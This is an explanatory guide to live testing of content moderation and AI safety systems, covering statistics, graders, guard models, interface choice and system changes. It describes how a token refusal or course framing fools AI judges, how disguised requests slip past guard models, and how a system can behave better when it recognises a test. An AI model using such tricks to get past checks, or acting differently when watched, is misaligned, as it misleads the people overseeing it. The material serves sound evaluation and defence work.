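Minimal edits meant to make a harmful message harmless can easily leave the harm in. When Tuzhykov first had Google's Gemini edit scam messages this way, a separate AI model judged 38 of the 71 results still harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 edited by Anthropic's Claude. If those items had stayed in the test, correct flags would have counted as false alarms. Researchers can catch such errors by having a person or model label every item without seeing its intended label. Tuzhykov used the separate model for this, rewrote the faulty items, and personally reviewed the remaining disagreements.

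Another problem with AI-written items is that the system may classify one model's writing more accurately than another's. Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful messages that Claude wrote and 89.5% of Gemini's, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) from Alibaba's Qwen, which Tuzhykov had held back as a check. The Qwen sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the headline rates are optimistic. Human-written items would be a better check, and Tuzhykov had planned to use some but ran out of time.

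Some pairs test for bias instead of harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared the scores that five commercial moderation services gave to sentences that differed only in the group they named, for example a minority or the corresponding majority. A difference in score therefore can't come from one group's examples being harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the hate speech score by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05.

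### Group the items into functional tests

A *functional test suite* groups its items by the ability they test, so that researchers can see where a system fails as well as how often. HateCheck introduced this approach to hate speech detection. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and listed 59 abilities that a detector might need. They kept the 29 for which they could write short English texts with a clear correct answer, and dropped humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Of the 29 resulting tests, 18 cover kinds of hate and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. The suite contains 3,728 items.

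In December 2020, Google's Perspective missed 10.5% of the hateful test items and flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on harmless items varied widely by type. It correctly allowed 98% of harmless swearing, but only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and fewer than a fifth of those that quoted hate speech to condemn it. A developer could respond by adding such sentences to the training data.

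Passing a functional test proves less than failing it, because a system that handles all the test sentences about Muslims correctly lacks one known weakness but may still fail on a phrasing the test left out. The tests also have to be adapted to each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages and had to drop reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

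Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger audit of commercial services between March and August 2024, sending more than five million queries. The table shows their results on two datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Civil Comments: miss rate | Civil Comments: false alarm rate | SBIC: miss rate | SBIC: false alarm rate |
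|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Google's low miss rate on Civil Comments is weak evidence of accuracy because the service also flagged most of the harmless comments. All five services missed far more on SBIC. Perspective's miss rate was 21% on Civil Comments and 55% on SBIC, so a vendor could honestly advertise either figure. These figures do not measure miss rates on real traffic.

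The services have changed since 2024, and Google is retiring Perspective. Chance and Chang found that newer systems, which apply a written policy to each post, still struggle with reclaimed slurs. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

### Choose the interface that real users meet

Researchers should test a system through the same interface that its ordinary users use, because a company may handle blocked requests differently in its app and its developer interface, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The audits of commercial moderation services measured classifiers as vendors sell them. A platform that buys a classifier sets its own threshold and may add human reviewers, so its error rates will differ from those in the audits.

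The researcher should keep the test account's default settings, start a new conversation for each item, and send the items in random order. If the company starts treating the account as suspicious partway through, random order will at least help spread the effect across the types of item. The test log should record the time, the exact input, the full response and any version identifier.

Test software can change the input too. The vendor's software for testing Tuteliq Detect could label a speaker only as an adult or as unknown, so 77 conversations that Tuzhykov had written with a child in them reached the service without a label identifying the child.

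### Repeat each input

Even an unchanged system can give different answers to the same input. Tuzhykov sent all 2,332 test messages three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run.

Suppose a researcher has 100 harmful prompts. Five always get through the safety system, 20 get through one time in ten, and 75 never do. In a single run, about seven prompts would get through. If the researcher sends every prompt ten times, each prompt in the group of 20 has a $1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$ chance of getting through at least once, so about 18 of the 100 prompts will. The miss rate per attempt is 7%, and the share of prompts that succeed within ten attempts is 18%. An attacker who can retry will care more about the second figure, and researchers should state which one they are reporting.

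Repeating a prompt shows how stable the answers are, but it doesn't add new prompts. Sending 100 prompts ten times each covers only a tenth as many prompts as sending each of 1,000 prompts once.

### Check how well people agree on the grades

Someone has to decide whether each item was harmful and whether the system handled it correctly. For some services the second decision is simple. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged if the service recommended any action beyond recording it. This choice still affected the results. In gambling cases, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Grading a chat reply is harder because it may contain a refusal, harmless background and one step that would help someone cause harm.

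Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each grader calls 90% of replies safe, chance agreement is 82%, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

HateCheck's five graders per item reached 0.93 on a related measure of agreement, partly because Röttger and colleagues had avoided disputed cases. Two members of Hartmann's team reached only about 0.6 when they classified a sample of the services' errors, even after discussing the categories. They also found errors in the datasets' labels. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

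Low agreement may mean that the rule is unclear, in which case the graders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and grade a new sample independently. In other cases, people disagree about the content itself. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. They compared the systems against both a single combined label for each post and the share of annotators who chose it, which distinguishes a three-to-two split from a unanimous verdict. Tuzhykov had no second human grader, so nobody knows how many of the labels another person would dispute.

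### Test the automated judge

A large live test produces more replies than people can read, so researchers often have an AI model grade them. The model's verdict can depend on a reply's style as well as its content. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this with 600 published replies from jailbreak experiments, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added a fixed sentence or two before or after each reply, left the reply itself unchanged, and counted how often eight AI judges changed a correct verdict.

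GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when a token refusal preceded the harmful text. Its repeated verdicts on identical replies without the refusal differed only 0.5% of the time, so random variation can't explain the result. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced the figure only to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that companies also use in deployed services, changed 12.3% of its verdicts when a preface presented the material as part of a university course.

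Other judges did much better. The token refusal changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, and none of the additions changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A shorter prompt that asked only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present reduced GPT-4o-mini's figure from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told the model to judge content and not tone, so researchers shouldn't assume that such an instruction works.

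People checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the original dataset had labelled a harmful reply as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues tested small and mid-sized general-purpose models. Current frontier models may well be harder to sway, but researchers still need to test each judge separately.

Such errors can also distort comparisons between systems. The token refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful replies from the open model Vicuna-13B but 8% of those from GPT-4. If one service's replies often begin with an apology but still contain harmful content, this judge would make that service look safer than it is.

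To check a judge, researchers can have people grade a random sample of its verdicts, including those it marked safe. They can also run the judge twice on the same replies, then add the sentences that Zhou and colleagues published and see whether more verdicts change. With enough human grades, they can correct the measured failure rate. If the judge misses a share $m_J$ of the harmful replies and wrongly marks a share $f_J$ of the harmless ones as harmful, then

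$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}} - f_J}{1 - m_J - f_J}$$

If 30% of a system's replies are really harmful, a judge with $m_J = 20\%$ and $f_J = 2\%$ will mark only 25.4% as harmful. If only 1% are harmful, it will mark 2.8%, and most of those replies will be harmless. For a good safety system, it is therefore worth having a person read every reply that the judge marks as harmful.

### Report intervals and count independent prompts

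If a researcher sends 300 independent harmful prompts and the system blocks them all, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. In general, with no misses in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about $3/n$.

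When there are some failures, the *Wilson interval* is a good default for a few hundred items. For an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

When a test finds no failures, the Wilson interval still includes failure rates above zero, while the simpler textbook interval shrinks to zero width. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of the harmless English messages in three of its six categories, but each category had fewer than 120 such messages, so the Wilson interval allows a false alarm rate of up to 3.2%.

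Both calculations assume independent prompts, and test sets often break that assumption. Researchers commonly write a template, such as "Write a story in which a chemist explains how to make X", and fill in different substances. If the system recognises the template, it will probably block all of the variants. The within-template correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike in outcome than any other two prompts, and 1 if they always get the same outcome. With $k$ variants per template, the effective sample size is

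$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If the 300 prompts are 30 templates with ten variants each and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective sample size is $300/5.5$, or about 55. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. The table shows how the bound depends on the design when $\rho$ is 0.5 and the system blocks every prompt.

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective sample | Upper bound on miss rate |
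|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 5.1% |

Ten times as many variants barely help, whereas 70 more templates would cut the bound by more than half without a single extra prompt.

An example shows why the higher bound is reasonable even after 300 successful blocks. If one template in ten hits a weakness in the system, and half of that template's variants get through, the overall miss rate is 5%. The chance that none of the researcher's 30 templates hits the weakness is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, and in that case the researcher will almost certainly see no failures. Other patterns with the same correlation give somewhat lower bounds, so the formula is a cautious approximation.

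Clustered test items tend to fail together. For example, templates produced 3,495 of the 3,901 items in the first version of HateCheck, and its 81 items with reclaimed slurs use only five different words. The commercial service SiftNinja classified all 15 items with one of those words correctly and the other 66 incorrectly. Its 18.5% score on these items therefore depends mostly on how many items Röttger and colleagues wrote with each word.

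When a test produces failures, researchers can check for clustering by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts and seeing whether the confidence interval widens. When it produces none, they cannot estimate $\rho$ from the results. They can use a value from a similar test that did produce failures, perhaps on an older version of the system, or make the worst-case assumption that all prompts from a template give the same result. Under that assumption, each template counts as one observation, and 30 templates without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

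Matched pairs make comparisons more precise. Tuzhykov translated 238 English messages into Ukrainian and looked only at the pairs where the service got one version right and the other wrong. It got only the English right in four pairs and only the Ukrainian right in seven. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so the results gave no evidence of a difference between the languages.

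### Replay documented incidents

Researchers who invent test items may overlook failures that happen in practice. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from real failures. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents involving AI systems and kept 68 conversations with credible evidence of what the chatbot had said. In one, from 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust. For each conversation, they wrote a matching version in which the chatbot behaves properly, which gave them 68 pairs.

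The researchers then replayed the conversations through ten moderation systems to see how many incidents each would have caught. They also gave three general-purpose AI models a list of the hazards in the dataset and asked them to catch the incidents.

| System | Incidents flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
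| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o, general-purpose | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
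| Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The false alarm rates here are the share of harmless conversations that each system flagged, whereas the paper divides false alarms by all flagged conversations. LLM Guard flagged 35 of 68 harmless conversations, a rate of 51%. The paper's method gives 35 out of 87, or 40%.

Most of the systems would have missed about half or more of the incidents, but that doesn't mean they all worked badly. More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved misinformation, and a filter for hate speech isn't designed to catch a chatbot inventing a refund policy. The general-purpose models had an advantage because their instructions listed the hazards in the dataset. The results show that a company can't rely on an off-the-shelf moderation filter to prevent this range of failures.

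The scoring also favoured systems that couldn't process a whole conversation. For these systems, Le Jeune and colleagues counted an incident as caught if the system flagged any message, including the user's, but in the corrected versions they counted only flags on the chatbot's messages. A filter that flagged the user's provocative question would get credit for catching the incident and no penalty for flagging the same question in the corrected version.

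With 68 incidents, the Wilson intervals run from 5% to 20% for Perspective and from 6% to 22% for OpenAI Moderation, so the test can't rank them. Even the two zeros are compatible with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the dataset as a quantitative benchmark and note that it omits incidents that companies kept private.

Replaying an old conversation works best on filters, which can process both sides of it. A researcher testing a complete chat service can send only the user's messages, and the conversation may diverge from the original after the first new reply.

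### Create test accounts

Some safeguards depend on who the user is, so researchers need accounts that represent different people. For example, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested the Instagram safety tools that Meta had advertised for teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, ran a first round of tests in March 2025, then did a full review in June and July with researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group.

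The researchers took their rules from Meta's announcements. Companies publish many such announcements. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found 352 press releases and safety blogs from YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat over about five years and sorted the features they described. A promise that adults can't message teenagers who don't follow them is simple to test. The researcher sends such a message from an adult account and checks whether it arrives.

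The Instagram test had five steps:

1. The researchers listed the safety features that a user could see and that they could test. Meta's list had 53 entries, and they tested 47.
2. They created accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent, and an adult or teenager with bad intentions. The teen accounts kept all the default settings, and the researchers tested them both immediately and after two weeks.
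3. For each feature, they wrote scenarios that specified the accounts involved and what the feature should do. In some the teenager used Instagram normally, in others the teenager tried to get around a restriction, and in others an outsider did.
4. They ran the scenarios in the ordinary iPhone app and recorded the screen.
5. They graded each feature. Green meant that it worked as described, and yellow that it worked with serious limitations. Red meant that it no longer existed or that a user could get around it in under three minutes.

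Eight of the 47 features were rated green (17%), nine yellow (19%) and 30 red (64%). In March, an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, but Meta later fixed this. Daily Sabah reports that anti-bullying filters did not react even to harassing phrases that Meta had used to publicize the filters. A mode that silences notifications at night worked, as did the requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings. The abusive messages went only to other test accounts.

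According to First Amendment Watch, Meta replied that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It also said the report was not constructive feedback. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a filter that a determined teenager can evade in three minutes may still protect many who never try. Fairplay states that the test didn't measure how often teenagers encounter harm. But Meta's strongest public figures don't show that the tools work. Meta reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the default restrictions, which shows how many have the tools switched on, and that 94% of parents in a survey it commissioned find Teen Accounts helpful.

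The 64% figure is a share of announcements, some of which describe changes to an existing tool, not a share of the risks that teenagers face. The researchers tested nearly the whole list, so the result depends much more on the grading rule than on sampling error. Someone who accepts tools with serious limitations as working would count 17 of 47 (36%) instead of eight. Readers can at least use the screen recordings and published rule to regrade the tools themselves.

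A follow-up covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*, researchers from New York University and Northeastern University used child and adult test accounts from December 2025 to June 2026 to check whether each tool worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports that 51 of 86 tools (59%) failed. This rate isn't evidence of a slight improvement since 2025, because the new audit covered more platforms and counted tools buried in settings as failures, whereas the earlier one could give such a tool a yellow grade.

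In one failure described by Egypt Independent, a child account began to type "eating disorder" into Instagram's search bar, and the app suggested misspelled versions that could get around its own restrictions. TikTok responded to the audit by saying that an internal review had confirmed its teen safety features work as intended. Outsiders can repeat the researchers' searches but can't examine that review.

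## Ways a live test can mislead

A live test can mislead researchers even if it is large and carefully graded. They may attribute a result to the wrong component, test an interface that ordinary users never see, or average results from two versions of the system. The system may also behave better during the test than at other times. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

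### The wrong component gets the credit

The experiment with the guard model Jev showed that a count of unanswered requests includes both the guard's blocks and refusals by the model it protects, so readers may credit the guard with all of them.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a live test can be. They put a guard model called WildGuard in front of two open models, sent 100 harmful prompts per condition, and counted the guard's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. They changed only the text that the guard received, keeping the guard, the models and the underlying requests the same.

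| What the guard received | Guard blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first condition, the request was in a part of the input that WildGuard can't process but the model behind it can. The last condition can easily occur in an experiment, because test software may store the original request next to the disguised one and pass the wrong one to the guard. It can't occur in a deployed service, because attackers don't supply an undisguised copy of their request. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest benefit they had measured for another defence fell from 63 percentage points to 3, and was no longer statistically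 significant, once the defence received only what an attacker would send. They found no results by other teams that this mistake had inflated, so nobody knows how common it is.

Similar refusal totals can also have different causes. In one comparison, a system whose guard could process the whole input refused 100 of 100 requests, and a system whose guard could process only part of it refused 91. The first guard made 99 of the 100 refusals, but the second made none of the 91, which all came from the model behind it. When a more compliant model was used, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests with no guard, 2% with the first guard, and about 60% with guards of the second type. A company that credited the second guard with the 91 refusals and then switched to the more compliant model would lose most of its protection.

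Even an exact count of blocks doesn't show how much harm a guard prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts anyway. In one condition, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 disguised prompts, but the number of harmful answers fell only from 57 to 48. Measuring the guard's contribution requires sending the same prompts with the guard on and off.

Whoever runs the guard can easily and exactly separate its blocks from the model's refusals. When WildGuard blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed refusal text and never queries the model, so no prompt can count as both a block and a refusal, and a search for the fixed text finds every block. An outside researcher doesn't know that text, and a service may word its blocks much like the model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used status codes, response times and wording to tell blocks and refusals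 apart from outside. They scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of blocks found. Outsiders can therefore separate the two on some systems, but checking the results requires examples whose true cause is known. Outsiders seldom have such examples, and a company can change the signals at any time.

A test may be misleading if a component gives the same verdict on every input. The guards that couldn't process part of the input blocked none of the 100 harmful requests placed in that part, and none of 200 harmless ones. A tester who sent only harmful requests might have called these guards inaccurate, when they had received nothing to classify.

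Researchers who run the system themselves should log the exact text each component receives and publish both counts. Outsiders can use any labels the service provides, such as the reason categories in Anthropic's developer interface, and can sometimes compare the service with the same model running without a guard. If they can do neither, they should attribute the result to the whole system.

### The test uses the wrong interface

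A company's consumer app may add instructions, web search, filters and links to official information, while developers who build on the same model often have to add their own. Researchers still like the developer interface because a program can send it thousands of questions and record every answer.

A test before the November 2026 US midterm elections led to a dispute over this choice. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, using questions that people commonly type into Google. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports 151,872 answers so far in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong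 or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported in November that Anthropic objected to the method because part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

Comparing the two interfaces is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how many questions the testers sent through the web interface. Suppose they sent a different set of 150 questions through each interface and found a third of the answers wrong on both. The true error rates could still differ by about 11 percentage points. Sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day would be more informative, because the testers could see which answers changed.

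The developer results are still relevant despite Anthropic's objection, because other companies build products on that interface and voters may use them. If the safeguards were inactive there, the one-in-three figure could be too high for Claude's own app but about right for a product whose developer had added no safeguards. Reporting a separate rate for each interface would have avoided most of the argument.

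The collection method can also affect results. Gardner reports that, in the same study, 32% of Spanish answers about voting were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal may come from a safeguard, but an error may come from the connection or the software that collected the answers. Readers can't tell from the combined figure whether the services were more cautious in Spanish or just less reliable.

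When researchers can't automate tests of an app, they sometimes build an approximation of it from separate components. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this for ChatGPT in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They combined OpenAI's language models with its moderation endpoint, a classifier offered to developers, and counted a text as blocked if either component rejected it. Earlier research had suggested that ChatGPT worked this way.

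Dai and colleagues tested Wikipedia pages. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of them, and GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2%. The combined rate is therefore between 2.4% and 3.6%, and the endpoint accounts for at least two-thirds of it. One passage the endpoint flagged was about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT doesn't block everything the endpoint flags, ordinary users would never encounter many of the blocks in the researchers' approximation of it. They could have checked this by entering a few dozen flagged pages into ChatGPT by hand.

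Users of the same app may also get different results. States United's *AI and Elections* tested voting questions with a free ChatGPT account and with Google's AI, both in a private browsing session and in an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. The researchers collected 402 responses in early 2026. The tools did not consistently direct users to authoritative sources in any of the conditions, so the problem was not limited to one kind of account.

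The clearest warning sign of an interface mismatch is that a safeguard the company describes as a feature of its app, such as a box with official voting information, never appears in the test results. Researchers who have to use the developer interface can check a random sample of their inputs in the app.

### The system changes during the study

The companies were also changing their services while the voting test was running. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, describes stronger election safeguards. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Claude's voting information would come from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that a similar feature was live in ChatGPT by 20 October.

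An average over October may not match any version of the chatbot. If the chatbot gave wrong answers 40% of the time in the first half of the month and 20% in the second half, the average would be 30%. That would understate the error rate for early October and overstate it for anyone deciding whether to trust the chatbot on election day.

#### Repeating the same test

Researchers can detect changes by sending the same inputs at regular intervals. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public need such monitoring to understand how AI affects politics. Metaxa also helped Dai and colleagues build AI Watchman, a monitoring system.

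AI Watchman uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Every two weeks it prompts AI models to repeat the text of each page, then counts the refusals. The text stays the same each time, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

In late summer 2025, the system recorded two changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September, and GPT-4.1's rose afterwards. Dai and colleagues note that both increases coincided with prominent political news, but say they can only speculate about the cause.

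These percentages are based on only a few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages. Dai and colleagues collected about ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel was about four pages. If four pages each switched in a random direction, all four would switch towards refusal one time in 16. The system tracks hundreds of topics, so some jumps of this size will occur by chance.

To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent four of the pages to the model another 100 times each.

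| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular test | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 repeats for "Abortion", the model avoided the request without openly refusing. The repeats show that refusals of these pages were not due to chance, but they don't show the refusal rates in August, because nobody ran 100 repeats then. The earlier single runs provide some evidence, since a page with a 75% refusal rate would be answered in four rounds in a row only 0.4% of the time. A long record of answers followed by frequent refusals therefore suggests a real change, and Dai and colleagues reasonably conclude that refusals probably increased.

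Changes in the measurement can look like changes in the system. AI Watchman identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers compiled from each model's first round of answers. If an update changes how a model words its refusals, the measured refusal rate could fall while the model refuses just as often. In mid-August 2025 the researchers began to shorten and resend pages that a model had refused as too long. Such refusals had made up 103 of the 166 in GPT-4.1's first round, so this change alone could lower the measured rate.

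The drop in refusals from 3.9% of pages with GPT-4.1 to 1.2% with GPT-5 has a similar problem. GPT-5 more often changes or leaves out part of a text without saying that it refuses, and AI Watchman doesn't count these answers as refusals. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so some of the drop is probably real, but it isn't possible to tell how much from these figures. Regrading a sample of both models' answers by the same rule would help to estimate it.

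#### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Monitoring thousands of texts is slow, and each round of AI Watchman takes about ten days. Faster methods look for small changes in a model's word choices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some services report for each token (a word or part of a word). It checked 189 service endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Thirty-four of these suspected changes affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

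Many services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for inputs on which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely choice, because even a slight change to the model can then alter the output. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

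A safety monitor could use the same idea. Items that the system refuses about half the time should respond to small changes in the rules, while items that it always or never refuses will respond only to large ones. But the borderline items must be repeated many times because their results also vary the most by chance. Methods that track the model's word choices won't detect a change to a separate classifier or an account rule, so researchers also have to monitor refusals.

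Researchers may also get a different model from the one they asked for. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and a seller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the requested model lets through 5% of harmful requests and the cheaper substitute lets through 50%. If the seller sends a tenth of the requests to the substitute, researchers will measure a miss rate of 9.5%, almost double the requested model's actual rate.

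It is difficult to detect this because honest sellers also run a model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these differences. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Send about 200 ordinary prompts and collect the answers.
2. Run the claimed model locally to calculate how surprising each answer is. For token $t$, let $s_t$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, $H_t$ the expected value of $s_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score for an answer is

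$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

3. Adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of a seller's legitimate settings.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and compare the count with the highest number that honest settings would normally produce.

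The test's false positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It never detected the substitution in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. Two older tests detected nothing at the 10% substitution rate once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same legitimate differences. These tests don't help with closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because outsiders don't have the weights. Researchers can only check whether a service running a closed model has changed since their last test.

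#### When the change affects one group in an experiment

Experiments with a control group can usually withstand changes during the study, because a change affects both groups, unless it affects one more than the other. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the algorithmic one. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

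Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues responded in 2024 with *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that, during the experiment, Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures against election misinformation. These measures changed the ranking algorithm, which reduced misinformation in the group that used it.

Suppose that material from untrustworthy sources makes up 5% of both Facebook's chronological feed and its normal algorithmic feed, but 3% of the algorithmic feed under emergency measures. An experiment during the emergency would correctly find less of this material in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. But readers would be wrong to conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm reduces misinformation.

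Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, and their paper had cautioned that results might differ at other times. The dispute is mostly about which version of the algorithm the results describe. Bagchi and colleagues have the stronger case here, since people read a result about "the algorithm" as one about the normal version. The criticism doesn't prove that the normal algorithm spreads more misinformation than a chronological feed, because the experiment didn't test that version under normal conditions throughout.

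A sudden shift within the control group is a warning sign that the company may have changed something during the test. Researchers who work with the company can require it to log every relevant change, then analyse the periods before and after each change separately. Other researchers can collect the company's announcements and send the same small set of inputs every day to detect changes. In both cases, the report should give the dates its conclusion covers.

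### The system or its owner recognises the test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road. The operator of a safety system could cheat in a similar way, because it receives every test input and knows which account sent it.

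A safety system can also treat a test differently from ordinary use without anyone intending to deceive the researchers. A burst of harmful prompts may move the test account to stricter settings that a first-time attacker wouldn't face. Published test prompts may end up in a classifier's training data, and the classifier may then block those prompts but miss new ones of the same kind.

If a system recognises a share $d$ of the test prompts and blocks all of those, a true miss rate of $m$ will be measured as $(1-d)m$. For example, if the true miss rate is 20% and the system recognises half the prompts, the measured rate will be 10%, no matter how many prompts the test includes.

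#### What theory says about manipulated audits

Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan studied a related problem in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020). A nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour can claim that the reason was their shoes. The person cannot disprove this from one refusal. They would need a contradictory decision, such as the bouncer letting in someone else in the same shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan showed that an online service can likewise give false reasons for its decisions, and that finding a contradiction may take many queries.

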